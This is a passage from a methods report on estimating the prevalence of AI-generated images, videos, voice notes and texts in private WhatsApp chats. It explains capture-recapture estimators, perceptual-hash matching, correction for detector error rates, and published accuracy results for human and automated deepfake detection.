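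share of deliveries = Σ(a ÷ d) ÷ Σ(m ÷ d)

Suppose one recruit has 40 contacts and received 10 AI-generated items among 400 deliveries, while another has 10 contacts and received none among 100. The raw share is 10 out of 500, or 2%. Dividing each recruit's counts by their number of contacts gives a weighted share of 0.25 ÷ (10 + 10), or 1.25%.

The share of items is much harder to estimate this way. As with a volunteer panel, researchers would first have to estimate how far each item spread, and the recruits' contact counts do not help with that. The sample would also contain many copies of the same videos, because friends would donate from the same groups.

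## Capture-recapture: estimating unseen items from overlap

Tiplines, panels and chains of recruits all miss items, and none of them alone can show how many. Comparing two collections helps, because collections that miss fewer items overlap more. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate the total number of items, including those in neither collection.

The method comes from counting animals. A biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 80 fish and finds marks on 20. If the marked fish have mixed with the others, about a quarter of all the fish in the lake carry a mark, so the lake holds about 400. With n1 fish in the first catch, n2 in the second and m in both,

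estimated total = n1 × n2 ÷ m

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) traces this formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

### Two collections of AI-generated items

Researchers don't have to mark a video, because they can recognise it when it turns up again. Suppose that in one month a tipline receives 300 distinct AI-generated items, a volunteer panel receives 200, and 30 are in both. The tipline received 30 of the panel's 200 items, or 15%. If it also received 15% of all AI-generated items, the total would be 300 / 0.15 = 2,000. The two collections contain 470 distinct items, so about 1,530 would be in neither.

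The formula tends to overshoot when the overlap is small, and gives no answer when m is zero. Chapman's correction of 1951 deals with both problems:

estimated total = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here it gives 301 × 201 ÷ 31 − 1, or about 1,950. The standard error is about 300, so the 95% interval is roughly 1,400 to 2,500. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small overlap of 30, which could easily have been 25 or 36.

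Capture-recapture works without knowing the reporting ratio, which is the main problem with a tipline's contents. If a scandal makes users twice as likely to report every AI-generated item, and reports are still rare, the tipline's 300 items and the 30 in the overlap both roughly double. The estimate is still 600 × 200 ÷ 60 = 2,000.

### Four assumptions

The estimate is right on average only if the set of items does not change, the matching is perfect, the sources are independent and every item has the same chance of capture.

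A closed set neither gains nor loses items between the two collections. If the tipline's items came from early in the month and the panel's from late in the month, and new items replaced half of those in circulation in between, the overlap would fall from 30 to 15 and the estimate would double to 4,000. Running both sources over the same weeks avoids most of this. Paris and colleagues accounted for turnover using 15 half-yearly crawls of German university websites. The overlap between two crawls shrank steadily as the time between them grew, because about 27% of web addresses disappeared each year. By extending this trend back to a gap of zero, they estimated that each crawl had captured about 46% of the pages it could have reached.

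Independence means that an item's presence in one collection doesn't change its chance of being in the other. If the study made panel donors suspicious and they forwarded their doubtful videos to the tipline, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. Too little overlap makes the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an experiment that searched a body of computer-checked mathematics for citations in two ways, by label and by name. A citation needs only one of the two, so few citations appeared in both lists, which pushed the estimate up. Something similar would happen on WhatsApp if people reported clumsy fakes without passing them on, and passed on convincing ones without reporting them.

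### Why popularity spoils the estimate

The assumption that every item has the same chance of being caught causes the most trouble. Suppose that 200 of the imaginary network's 4,000 AI-generated items are popular, and that the tipline and the panel each catch a popular item with probability 50%. The other 3,800 are rare, and each source catches a rare item with probability 1%.

| Items | True number | In the tipline | In the panel | In both |
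|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Rare | 3,800 | 38 | 38 | 0.4 |
| All | 4,000 | 138 | 138 | 50.4 |

The formula gives 138 × 138 ÷ 50.4, or about 380, less than a tenth of the true number. The usual 95% interval, about 310 to 440, would give a researcher no sign of the error. More than a third of the panel's items are also in the tipline, but nearly all of those are popular. The estimate is too low because the formula applies that share to all items, when the tipline caught only 1% of the rare ones.

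If p is an item's chance of being in the tipline and q its chance of being in the panel, then in large collections

estimate ≈ true number ÷ (1 + Cov(p, q) ÷ (mean p × mean q))

In the example the denominator is 10.6. The error disappears if the covariance is zero, which happens whenever one of the sources catches all items equally often. Paris and colleagues make the same point about web crawls, where comparing a lopsided crawl with a uniform sample still gives the right coverage. But nobody has a uniform sample of the items on WhatsApp.

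The covariance between an item's chances of appearing in a tipline and in a panel is almost certainly positive, because both favour items that have spread widely. The 2019 Indian tipline, for example, caught 67% of the widely shared images. The simple estimate is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a large factor.

Yeo, McCrea and Roberts (2017), in *A novel application of mark-recapture*, ran into this problem with illegal ivory on eBay's British site. They recorded listings for antique ivory once a week for eight weeks, and two former law enforcement experts picked out the elephant ivory. In the statistical model that fitted best, about 9% of sellers had a 54% chance of turning up in a given week and the rest had a 2% chance. The model estimated that there were 710 sellers, with a standard error of 1,125, and the researchers said they could draw no conclusion from it. This imprecise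 estimate is more useful than a narrow interval around the wrong number because it shows how little the data reveal about the occasional sellers.

### Splitting items by popularity

One remedy is to estimate popular and rare items separately and add the results. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for such estimates, gives the formal basis. The sources need to be independent only among items that share the same measured characteristics. In the example, the estimates are 100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200 popular items and 38 × 38 ÷ 0.38 = 3,800 rare ones, both correct.

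Real overlaps are whole numbers, however. In about two months out of three, no rare item would appear in both sources, and Chapman's formula would give an estimate of 1,520 rare items. In a month with one match, it would give 760. Both are closer to the truth than the estimate of 380 for all items, but still far too low. To expect even ten matches among the rare items, the tipline and the panel would each have to catch about five times as many of them.

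They would also need a measure of popularity that covers both sources. The number of donated groups in which an item appears wouldn't work, because an item known only from the tipline would score zero. WhatsApp's forwarding label is available in principle for both, but different copies of one item can carry different labels, and forwarding a message to the tipline adds one to the message's hidden forwarding counter. Splitting items by type of content, such as politics, greetings and fraud, would be easier, but popularity would still vary widely within each type.

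### Adding a third source

With a third source, such as a set of watched public groups, researchers can observe some of the dependence between sources. An item can now be in any of seven combinations of sources, and only the number in none of them is missing. A log-linear model describes the logarithm of the expected number in each combination as a sum of terms. There is one term for the overall level, one for each source and one for each pair's tendency to catch the same items. These seven terms fit the seven counts exactly, and imply that

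unseen items = (in all three × only in A × only in B × only in C) ÷ (only in A and B × only in A and C × only in B and C)

The pairs no longer have to be independent, but the researcher must assume that the dependence between A and B is equally strong among items C caught and items C missed.

Popularity breaks that assumption too. If the public groups also catch popular items with probability 50% and rare ones with probability 1%, being in the panel multiplies an item's odds of being in the tipline by about 2.4 among items the public groups caught, and by about 24 among those they missed. About 25 items are in all three sources, 25.4 in each pair alone and 62.2 in each single source alone. The formula then gives about 370 unseen items and a total of about 660, still only a sixth of the true 4,000.

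A fourth or fifth source would reduce the error further, but the counts for each combination of sources soon become very small. Analysts then often drop some of the terms to stabilize the estimate. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, warn that the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong if the dropped terms were not zero.

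### A lower bound from items seen once and twice

The statistician Anne Chao took a more modest approach, which asks only how many items there must be at least. Let S be the number of distinct items seen, f1 the number seen exactly once and f2 the number seen exactly twice. Then

total ≥ S + f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

Suppose the tipline's 300 AI-generated items include 240 that were each reported by one user, 40 by two users and 20 by three or more. The bound is 300 + 240² ÷ 80 = 1,020. It is well above 300 because many items reported only once suggest that many others were not reported at all.

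The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If reports of an item arrive independently at an average of λ a month, the chance of no reports in a month is e^(−λ), the chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ), and the chance of exactly two is λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. When λ is the same for every item, f1² ÷ (2 × f2) equals the expected number of unseen items. When λ varies, the inequality shows that this expression is smaller than the expected number. Differences in popularity therefore weaken the bound but don't invalidate it. Fakes that nobody would ever report don't invalidate it either, because they only add to the unseen items.

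When the number of sources t is small, the added term is multiplied by (t − 1) ÷ t. With two equally large sources, this makes the bound identical to the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, so the misleading 380 would have been correct if the researcher had written "at least 380". With the three sources of the previous example, the bound rises only to about 440.

A tipline that responds quickly can invalidate the lower bound. If fact-checkers publish an answer soon after the first tip, other recipients may find it online and not write in. Fewer items then get a second report, so f2 falls and the estimated minimum could exceed the true number. Researchers also have to count users rather than messages, since one user may send the same video three times.

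### An assumption that no data can test

With a tipline and a panel, researchers have three counts: 270 items only in the tipline, 170 only in the panel and 30 in both. Let θ be the factor by which being in the panel multiplies an item's odds of being in the tipline. Then

unseen items = θ × 270 × 170 ÷ 30 = θ × 1,530

| θ | Meaning | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The sources tend to catch different items | about 1,240 |
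| 1 | The sources are independent | 2,000 |
| 3 | The sources tend to catch the same items | about 5,060 |
| 25 | As in the example with popular and rare items | about 38,700 |

Every row fits the three counts exactly. To choose between the rows, a researcher would need to know how many items are in neither source, which is what she is trying to estimate. More data would make the counts more precise without narrowing the choice of θ. More sources make θ more complicated but never remove it.

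Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues estimate how many civilians were killed in the 1999 Kosovo war from four lists that together name 4,400 people. Their estimate is 9,691 if two of the lists, based on refugee interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, are independent. It is 16,941 if they instead assume that the log-linear model for all four lists needs no four-way interaction term. They prefer the first assumption because the two organisations interviewed in similar places and did not try to include or exclude each other's witnesses. If being on one of these two lists multiplies the odds of being on the other by about 1.4, the first estimate rises to 12,942. When no assumption can be justified from the way the lists arose, they advise against producing any estimate.

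Epidemiologists have disagreed about the method for decades. The references in *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity* (2017) include studies that used it to estimate the number of opiate users in Barcelona and of people misusing drugs in Dundee. They also include a critique called *Recapture or Precapture?*, which concerns referrals between sources. If a clinic sends its patients to a treatment centre, their lists overlap because of the referral, however many drug users there are in the city. Others have kept the method but chosen the assumption more carefully. Regal and Hook, who had warned in 1991 about poorly chosen models, later studied three lists of spina bifida cases in upstate New York. They thought it more plausible that two particular lists were independent than that the three-way interaction term was zero.

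Whether the method is justified depends on what researchers know about how the lists were made, and for private chats they know some of this. Popular items are more likely to reach both a tipline and a panel, which makes θ larger than 1, probably much larger. If the matching is good and nothing else strongly reduces the overlap, a result such as 2,000 can therefore be treated as a minimum, but not as a best guess.

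Referrals are also common among sources of messaging data. Fact-checkers look for material in public groups as well as in their tiplines, so lists of published fact-checks and of items from watched groups are not independent. Researchers should use the items users sent to the tipline rather than those its editors published, and keep their own staff from forwarding items between sources.

### Deciding when two copies are the same item

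The overlap depends on recognising altered copies by their perceptual hashes, since an ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel does. PDQ, Facebook's hash for images, shrinks a picture to a small greyscale grid, breaks the grid into broad patterns of light and dark, and records in 256 bits whether each one is stronger or weaker than the median. (Kazemi and colleagues give the length as 64, probably because people usually write the hash as 64 hexadecimal digits.) Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, and recompressed copies of one picture in only a few, so the usual rule of counting a difference of fewer than 31 bits as a match leaves a wide margin.

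Missed matches make m too small and the estimate too high, while false matches do the reverse. If the software fails to match 6 of the 30 items in the overlap, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 2,500. If it instead adds 6 false matches to the 30, the estimate falls to about 1,670. False matches become more likely as collections grow, because the software compares every item in one collection with every item in the other. Collections of 300 and 200 items make 60,000 pairs, so one false match in every 10,000 pairs would produce about six.

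Some AI-generated items are especially hard to match. A genuine clip of a minister and the same clip with a cloned voice have almost identical frames, so matching by image hash would count them as one item. A face swap that changes a small part of the frame could have the same effect. Voice notes need a different kind of fingerprint. Blurring faces in panel data may cause missed matches, since a blurred portrait can differ too much from the sharp copy in the tipline. Researchers can avoid this by computing the hash before blurring.

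Text is even harder to match. Kazemi and colleagues tested their language model on pairs of messages and reported an F1 score of 0.73, a combined measure of missed and false matches on which 1 is perfect. The score averaged 0.85 for English and Hindi. The 257 groups of checkable claims on their tipline contained 2,536 different messages, so a researcher who treated only exact copies as the same item would have counted about ten times as many items.

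Similar images also have to be grouped the same way in both sources. The 2019 tipline had 23,597 groups of similar images, 5,811 of which matched at least one of the 977,246 distinct files in the public groups. The formula then gives about 4 million images. But the researchers had grouped only the tipline's images. If grouping reduced the number of files from the public groups in the same proportion, the estimate would be about 2.7 million. The two estimates differ only in how they define an item. Neither is a reliable count of the images on Indian WhatsApp, because popularity and the public groups' political focus also distort the overlap.

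The ivory study had the same difficulty. Identifying listings by item number gave an estimate of 360, and identifying them by title gave 1,614. When a seller reposts an unsold carving, the new listing gets a new number, so the two estimates measure different things.

Checking matches by hand helps catch errors. Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, matched records from two academic search engines by the word pairs in their titles, then inspected more than 4,000 matches and found mistakes in fewer than 2%. A check on WhatsApp media should also include pairs just beyond the threshold, such as those differing in 31 to 60 bits, because inspecting only accepted matches would not reveal missed ones.

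### What researchers have counted this way

The early web is the closest precedent for a population that nobody could list. In 1998 Lawrence and Giles compared the pages that six search engines returned and used the overlap to estimate how many pages existed. They presented the result as a minimum because they recognised that engines tended to index the same pages. In 2004 Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data with a model that let some pages be easier to find than others, and their estimate was about 2.5 times as high, according to Paris and colleagues. Lawrence and Giles had found in 1999 that search engines were much more likely to index sites with many links to them (*ART:Lawrence (NYT), Web Size* summarises the study). Popularity would have the same effect in chats.

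Bharat and Broder, in *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap*, were more sceptical. Search engines may start from the same pages, accept submissions from the same people and follow links in the same order, so Bharat and Broder did not treat the engines as independent samples and measured only their relative sizes. Khabsa and Giles did estimate a total. Microsoft Academic Search contained 41.8% of the papers that Google Scholar returned in their sample, and its index held about 47.8 million English documents, so they estimated that the web had at least 114 million such documents.

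Other researchers have applied the method to online crime, where the lists come from victims and investigators. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) used the overlap between two major sets of phishing site reports. Meurs and colleagues (2025) linked several datasets to estimate the total number of ransomware attacks in the Netherlands from 2019 to 2022. Their sources included incident response companies and the pages where attackers publish data from victims who refuse to pay. They made separate estimates for small, average and large businesses, a form of the splitting described above.

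*Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* (2018) proposes using two different methods to trace the people who received a false story, then applying the Lincoln-Petersen formula to the overlap. Because the two traces may not be independent, it suggests taking them from different platforms, such as Facebook and Twitter. A researcher would then have to recognise the same person on both. This method would estimate how many people one story reached, whereas the estimates in this section count items. No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to count AI-generated items in private chats.

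### From a number of items to a prevalence

To calculate prevalence, a researcher divides the estimated 4,000 AI-generated items by the number of all items. In the imaginary network that number is 100,000, so the prevalence is 4%. She could estimate the total from the same two sources by matching ordinary items as well as AI-generated ones. But a tipline receives few holiday photographs and birthday greetings, so the overlap for ordinary items would be small and consist mostly of rumours.

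Dividing the estimated number of AI-generated items by the estimated total would cancel some of the bias. If every AI-generated item had half the chance of capture of a comparable ordinary item, that difference alone would not bias either estimate, because multiplying all the chances by a constant doesn't change the result. The bias depends on how unevenly the chances are spread within each kind. AI-generated media may well consist of a few viral deepfakes and a great many pictures that hardly anyone sees, which would make its chances more uneven than those of other media. If the estimate were a tenth of the true number for AI-generated items and a fifth for the rest, a true prevalence of 4% would appear to be about 2%.

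Lower bounds don't solve this problem. Dividing "at least 400 AI-generated items" by "at least 20,000 items" gives 2%, but the true share could be higher or lower because the true counts could exceed these minimums by different proportions. A minimum prevalence requires a lower bound on AI-generated items and an upper bound on all items, and the overlap can't provide the upper bound.

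## Errors in labelling an item as AI-generated

The capture-recapture example assumed that the 300 items from a tipline and 200 from a panel had been correctly identified as AI-generated. In practice, people and software mislabel items, and when AI-generated items are rare, these errors can matter more than sampling error. If 2% of pictures are AI-generated and a tool wrongly flags 3% of the genuine ones, most of the pictures it flags will be genuine.

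### Labelling an item that carries no mark

Some AI-generated items carry a watermark or provenance metadata. The simplest way to identify the rest is to have a person look for flaws, such as garbled lettering, shadows that fall in the wrong direction or lips that do not match the voice.

Trained classifiers do the same job faster. A developer shows a model many genuine and synthetic examples, and the model learns to score new items. It flags items that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI-generated items but also flags more genuine ones. Researchers can also run several classifiers and accept a flag only when enough of them agree, as India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit does with its three-tool rule.

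Tracing an item's origin gives the strongest evidence. A search may find the real footage that somebody altered, or a copy older than any tool that could have faked it. For example, the 2014 lecture clip that India's national security adviser called a deepfake predates deepfake tools. But a wholly synthetic picture has no original, and most family photographs have no other copy online, so a failed search proves little. Tracing is also too slow to use on thousands of items.

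### From the flagged share to the true share

Let π be the true AI-generated share of a collection and F the share that a person or tool flags. The flagged items are the AI-generated ones that the test catches and the genuine ones that it gets wrong:

F = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in π gives F = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity, and therefore

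π = (F + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 items are AI-generated and a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

| | AI-generated | Genuine | All |
|---|---|---|---|
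| Flagged | 160 | 294 | 454 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,506 | 9,546 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 4.5% of items as AI-generated, and 65% of those flags are false. Correcting for the classifier's error rates gives the true share of AI-generated items: (0.0454 − 0.03) ÷ 0.77 = 2%, where 0.03 is the false positive rate and 0.77 is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

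The correction gives the true share only because the researcher knows the error rates. If the specificity is actually 95%, the classifier flags 650 items, and a researcher who assumes 97% will get a corrected share of 4.5%, more than double the true share. If it is actually 99%, the same assumption gives a corrected share of −0.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a different classification task, sets negative results to zero, but here zero would also be wrong. Edwards and colleagues treat an impossible result as a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the sample.

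Errors in the assumed sensitivity bias the estimate much less. If the true prevalence is 2% and the classifier catches 70% of AI-generated items instead of the assumed 80%, the corrected share is 1.7%. Overstating specificity by one percentage point raises the estimate by (1 − π) ÷ 0.77 points, where π is the prevalence, and overstating sensitivity by one point lowers it by π ÷ 0.77 points. At a prevalence of 2%, the effect of specificity is 49 times as large, because there are 49 genuine items for every AI-generated one.

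Researchers usually estimate both rates from test items whose origin they know. With n items in the collection, m AI-generated test items and r genuine ones, Rogan and Gladen's standard error is

√[F(1 − F) ÷ n + Se(1 − Se)π² ÷ m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − π)² ÷ r] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

where Se is sensitivity and Sp specificity. In the example, with 200 AI-generated and 500 genuine test items, it is about 1 percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0% to 4%. Labelling 100,000 items instead of 10,000 hardly changes this. Testing the classifier on 5,000 genuine items instead of 500 cuts the error to 0.4 points.

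In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and correcting for test errors lowers this to 2.4%. The standard error of the corrected figure is large, at 3.7 points, mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that most of the usual confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat sensitivity and specificity as known.

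### How well people do without tools

People now find it hard to recognise AI-generated video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips of people speaking. The volunteers correctly labelled 52.6% of the clips made with seven recent video generators and 76.0% of the real ones. The share of generated clips they recognised ranged from 76.5% for Grok Imagine to 25.2% for clips that the open model LTX 2.3 had made from a still image. Since the volunteers called 24% of real clips fake, 25.2% is about what they would have scored on generated clips with no visible flaws.

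With these error rates and a prevalence of 2%, people would flag about 25% of all videos, and 96% of those flags would be false. Labellers in a real study would probably flag fewer, because half of the clips in the test were fake and the volunteers labelled roughly half as fake. Labellers who expect fewer fakes have higher specificity but lower sensitivity.

For images, error rates depend heavily on the subject and on how many times the file has been shared. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on images in their original form and after being shared several times through messaging and social media apps.

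| AI-generated images recognised | Original | After sharing | After sharing, following brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 65% | 47% | 66% |
| War, disasters, politics and similar | 46% | 23% | 42% |

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies, of which 17 did not establish with confidence that people did better than chance at identifying AI-generated items. People did better than chance in all three results on voices, but in only three of seven on images and two of 24 on text.

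These tests help interpret the best-known count from private WhatsApp groups, in which Garimella and Chauchard labelled viral items by hand and classed about 1% as AI-generated. Even if all of those labels were wrong, the false-alarm rate would be only about 1%, so the labelling had high specificity. The count does not show how many AI-generated items the labellers missed. If they recognised half of them and raised no false alarms, the true share was about 2%.

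### Classifiers on shared pictures and videos

Messaging apps shrink and recompress pictures, which removes much of the fine detail that detectors rely on. Li and colleagues sent 10,000 genuine and 10,000 AI-generated images through WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat and five other services, between two and six times each. They then tested 17 detectors, nearly all of which they had fine-tuned on part of the same collection, and ten general-purpose models that accept images. The table shows some of the results.

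| Detector | AI images flagged, original | After sharing | Genuine images passed, original | After sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 79.4% | 92.7% | 90.0% |
| UnivFD | 64.8% | 44.6% | 64.9% | 70.8% |
| Fusing | 87.2% | 7.4% | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 88.2% | 98.9% |

Sharing mostly lowered sensitivity, though many detectors correctly labelled more genuine images than before. SAFE, the best detector on the original AI images, labelled almost every shared image genuine. Its sensitivity and specificity then add up to almost 100%, so the correction divides by nearly zero. SAFE would flag about 1% of any collection, whether 2% or 90% of it was AI-generated. DRCT-ConvB still performed very well after sharing, but with its false-alarm rate of 4.9%, 72% of its flags would be false at a prevalence of 2%.

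Photographing a screen or scanning a print reduced detection more. The share of AI images flagged by the DIRE detector fell from 90% to 1.4%. Li and colleagues did not test screenshots separately.

The images in that test came from generators that are now at least two years old. Newer detectors may cope better with compression. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tests five detectors on images saved at decreasing JPEG quality. From quality 100 to quality 30, the average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 91% to 75% for one recent detector but only from 93% to 90% for the detector the paper introduces. Developers tend to report good results for their own detectors, so this one should be tested independently. Accuracy also depends on the generator. At JPEG quality 50, the detector *DailyBench* (2026) favours was 74% accurate on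 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 85% accurate on images from Z-Image.

Posters, greeting cards and screenshots full of text are common in chats and may be harder for detectors to label correctly. *TextRich* (2026) tests detectors on such images made with GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's image generator. The best detector caught fewer of them after JPEG compression and downsizing.

Video detectors have fallen behind the generators. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on older face-swap videos. They measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item, where 50% is guessing. The AUCs ranged from 76% to 94% on an older collection but from 44% to 70% on clips from newer generators. Retraining the best detector on clips from a single open generator raised its AUC to at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, so much of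 the failure came from outdated training data. The clips had no captions or sound, unlike many videos on WhatsApp. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) got mixed results from a demonstration version of Nvidia's new video detector, which does not depend on watermarks.

Genuine photographs edited with AI cause a different problem, because modern editors regenerate the whole picture even to remove one road sign. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, found that no released detector exceeded an AUC of 58% on such edits. Detectors they retrained on one editor's output reached 93% to 100% on that editor's pictures but only 41% to 70% on another's. The retrained detectors also flagged pictures that had been through the editor but showed no change. Those flags are false positives under a definition that counts only changes to what a picture shows.

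### Voice notes and short texts

WhatsApp sends voice notes in a compressed format called Opus. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports that detection worsened under Opus even at 256 kilobits per second, a high rate for speech. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that ordinary compression harmed detection moderately and that neural codecs, which rebuild speech with a trained network, harmed it far more. If messaging apps adopt neural codecs, detectors could label more genuine recordings as AI-generated, because those recordings would contain synthetic sound.

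A detector designed for poor connections did much better. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports an equal error rate of 0.29% under Opus, meaning that at one threshold the detector missed 0.29% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.29% of genuine recordings. With that accuracy, only about 12% of flags would be false at a prevalence of 2%. The test varied the codec and the share of lost data, which are different problems from a cloned voice over loud music, the case India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit finds hardest to confirm.

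Dolezal and colleagues tested four text detectors on texts of 1 to 500 words. The best, Pangram v3, was perfect only on texts longer than 50 words, and many chat messages are shorter than that. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that an open version of Pangram caught 72% of AI-generated English texts in one benchmark but only 36% of those in other languages.

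### Why false-alarm rates don't transfer

Researchers need to know a detector's specificity on their own material, which published tests predict poorly. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve image detectors on 9,115 genuine smartphone photographs from the web. They set each detector's threshold so that the rates of misses and false alarms were equal on a test collection. With the threshold set on a collection of older synthetic images, UnivFD flagged only 0.2% of the smartphone photographs, but it also caught essentially none of the modern AI images. With the threshold set on a collection from 2026, it flagged 39.1% of the same photographs.

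Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms directly by running their detectors on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any text was AI-generated, so practically every flag was false. The open Pangram detector, set to flag 1% of human text in benchmarks, flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. As a check, they ran a newer commercial version on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. Using separate error rates for different kinds of page, they estimate that about 24% of pages on the crawlable web contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) does much the same for scientific papers, taking its false-alarm rate from papers from 2020 to 2022.

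Old WhatsApp collections could serve the same purpose. WhatsApp has already compressed the 1.6 million images from Indian political groups in 2018 and 2019, which include the posters and memes that a test on web photographs would miss. But newer phones reconstruct more of each picture with machine learning, and von Stryk and Keuper had almost no photographs from phones released since 2021. Researchers would need to add recent photographs that they themselves had taken and sent.

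### Whether several tools make the same mistakes

If two tools each flag 5% of genuine pictures and their mistakes are independent, they will both flag only 0.25%, but if they make the same mistakes, they will both flag 5%, and requiring them to agree won't reduce the error rate.

Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested three open classifiers on 2,000 images made with GPT-Image-2 and posted on X in April 2026, and on 2,000 genuine photographs from Flickr. The first flagged 85% of the AI images and 16.8% of the genuine ones, the second 79% and 5.5%, and the third 7.5% and 0.05%. If the classifiers' mistakes were independent, about 19 genuine photographs would have received two or more flags, but 33 did. The first two classifiers both build on an image model called SigLIP2, which may explain the overlap.

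Ali added a commercial classifier from the company Hive for 400 of the images. The last column of the table applies his error rates to a collection in which 2% of items are AI-generated.

| Flags required, out of four | AI images flagged | Genuine images flagged | False flags at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 98% | 28% | 93% |
| At least two | 89% | 2% | 52% |
| At least three | 63.5% | 0% | 0% to 59% |

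The last row gives a range because a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.8% is compatible with finding no false alarms among 200 genuine photographs. Requiring a second flag removed most false alarms and lowered sensitivity by only nine percentage points. But Hive's classifier alone did better than this voting rule, flagging 84% of the AI images and none of the genuine ones. The Flickr photographs were at least a decade old and had not been uploaded to X, so false-alarm rates could be quite different for pictures from a chat.

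Tools of different kinds are more likely to make different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues combined a trained classifier with Binoculars, a tool that measures how predictable a text is to a language model. On 1.77 million old English-language pages, the two tools flagged 5,278 of the same pages, compared with 5,422 expected by chance. Their misses were correlated, at 0.27 on one benchmark. Two detectors from the same developer had a correlation of 0.43, so the researchers left one out. Anyone who combines detectors by vote should measure the error rates of the whole rule instead of multiplying the rates of the separate tools.

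### Checking a random part of the sample

Researchers can avoid borrowed error rates altogether by sending experts a random selection of flagged items and another of unflagged items. The true share is then

π = F × (AI share of checked flagged items) + (1 − F) × (AI share of checked unflagged items)

In the example, the classifier flagged 454 of 10,000 items. Suppose experts check 200 of these and find that 70 are AI-generated, then check 500 of the other 9,546 and find two. The estimated share of AI-generated items is 0.0454 × 0.35 + 0.9546 × 0.004, or about 2.0%. Its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the experts had checked 700 items at random without a classifier.

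Checking only the flagged items would be a mistake, because each AI-generated item among the 500 unflagged ones adds 0.19 percentage points to the estimate. Researchers who also want the classifier's specificity have to weight the results, because each checked flagged item represents about 2.3 items and each checked unflagged item about 19. The experts found 130 genuine items among the flagged and 498 among the unflagged, which gives a specificity of 97% with weighting and 79% (498 ÷ 628) without it.

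The experts should not know which items the classifier flagged, since that could sway them. They also need the sharpest copy available and the surrounding conversation. In a panel like WhatsApp Explorer's, that means checking before the software blurs faces and the team deletes the originals. The results apply only to the collection they checked, so a new image generator or a different language would require another check.

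### When experts cannot tell

Experts will sometimes be unable to decide, and forcing them to guess would hide this. Suppose that they identify 60 of the 200 flagged items and 2 of the 500 unflagged items as AI-generated, and cannot decide on another 30 flagged and 10 unflagged items. The true share of AI-generated items is then 1.7% if all the undecided items are genuine and 4.3% if all of them are AI-generated. The 10 undecided unflagged items account for nearly three-quarters of that gap, so any further effort to trace origins should start with them.

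*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* addresses the more general case in which no test is certain. The method treats the truth as unknown and estimates it, along with the error rates, from how often several tests agree. Two tests give four combinations of results, but only three separate pieces of information because the shares add up to 100%. That is too few for the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and two error rates for each test. Three tests give seven pieces of information, enough for the seven unknowns, but only if the tests' mistakes are independent. As with capture-recapture, the data cannot show whether they are. Visokay and colleagues point out that shared misses bias their estimate downwards, because the model treats the lack of a flag from either tool as strong evidence that a person wrote the text.

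Testing people and tools on items of known origin is safer. Researchers can make pictures, videos and voice notes with current generators, take photographs and recordings with ordinary phones, and send them all through WhatsApp several times before mixing them into the sample. They can use the genuine items to measure specificity, whether or not an expert could recognise them as genuine. The synthetic items allow them to measure sensitivity only for the generators they chose, but this limitation matters less when prevalence is low.

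## How far provenance marks survive recompression and forwarding

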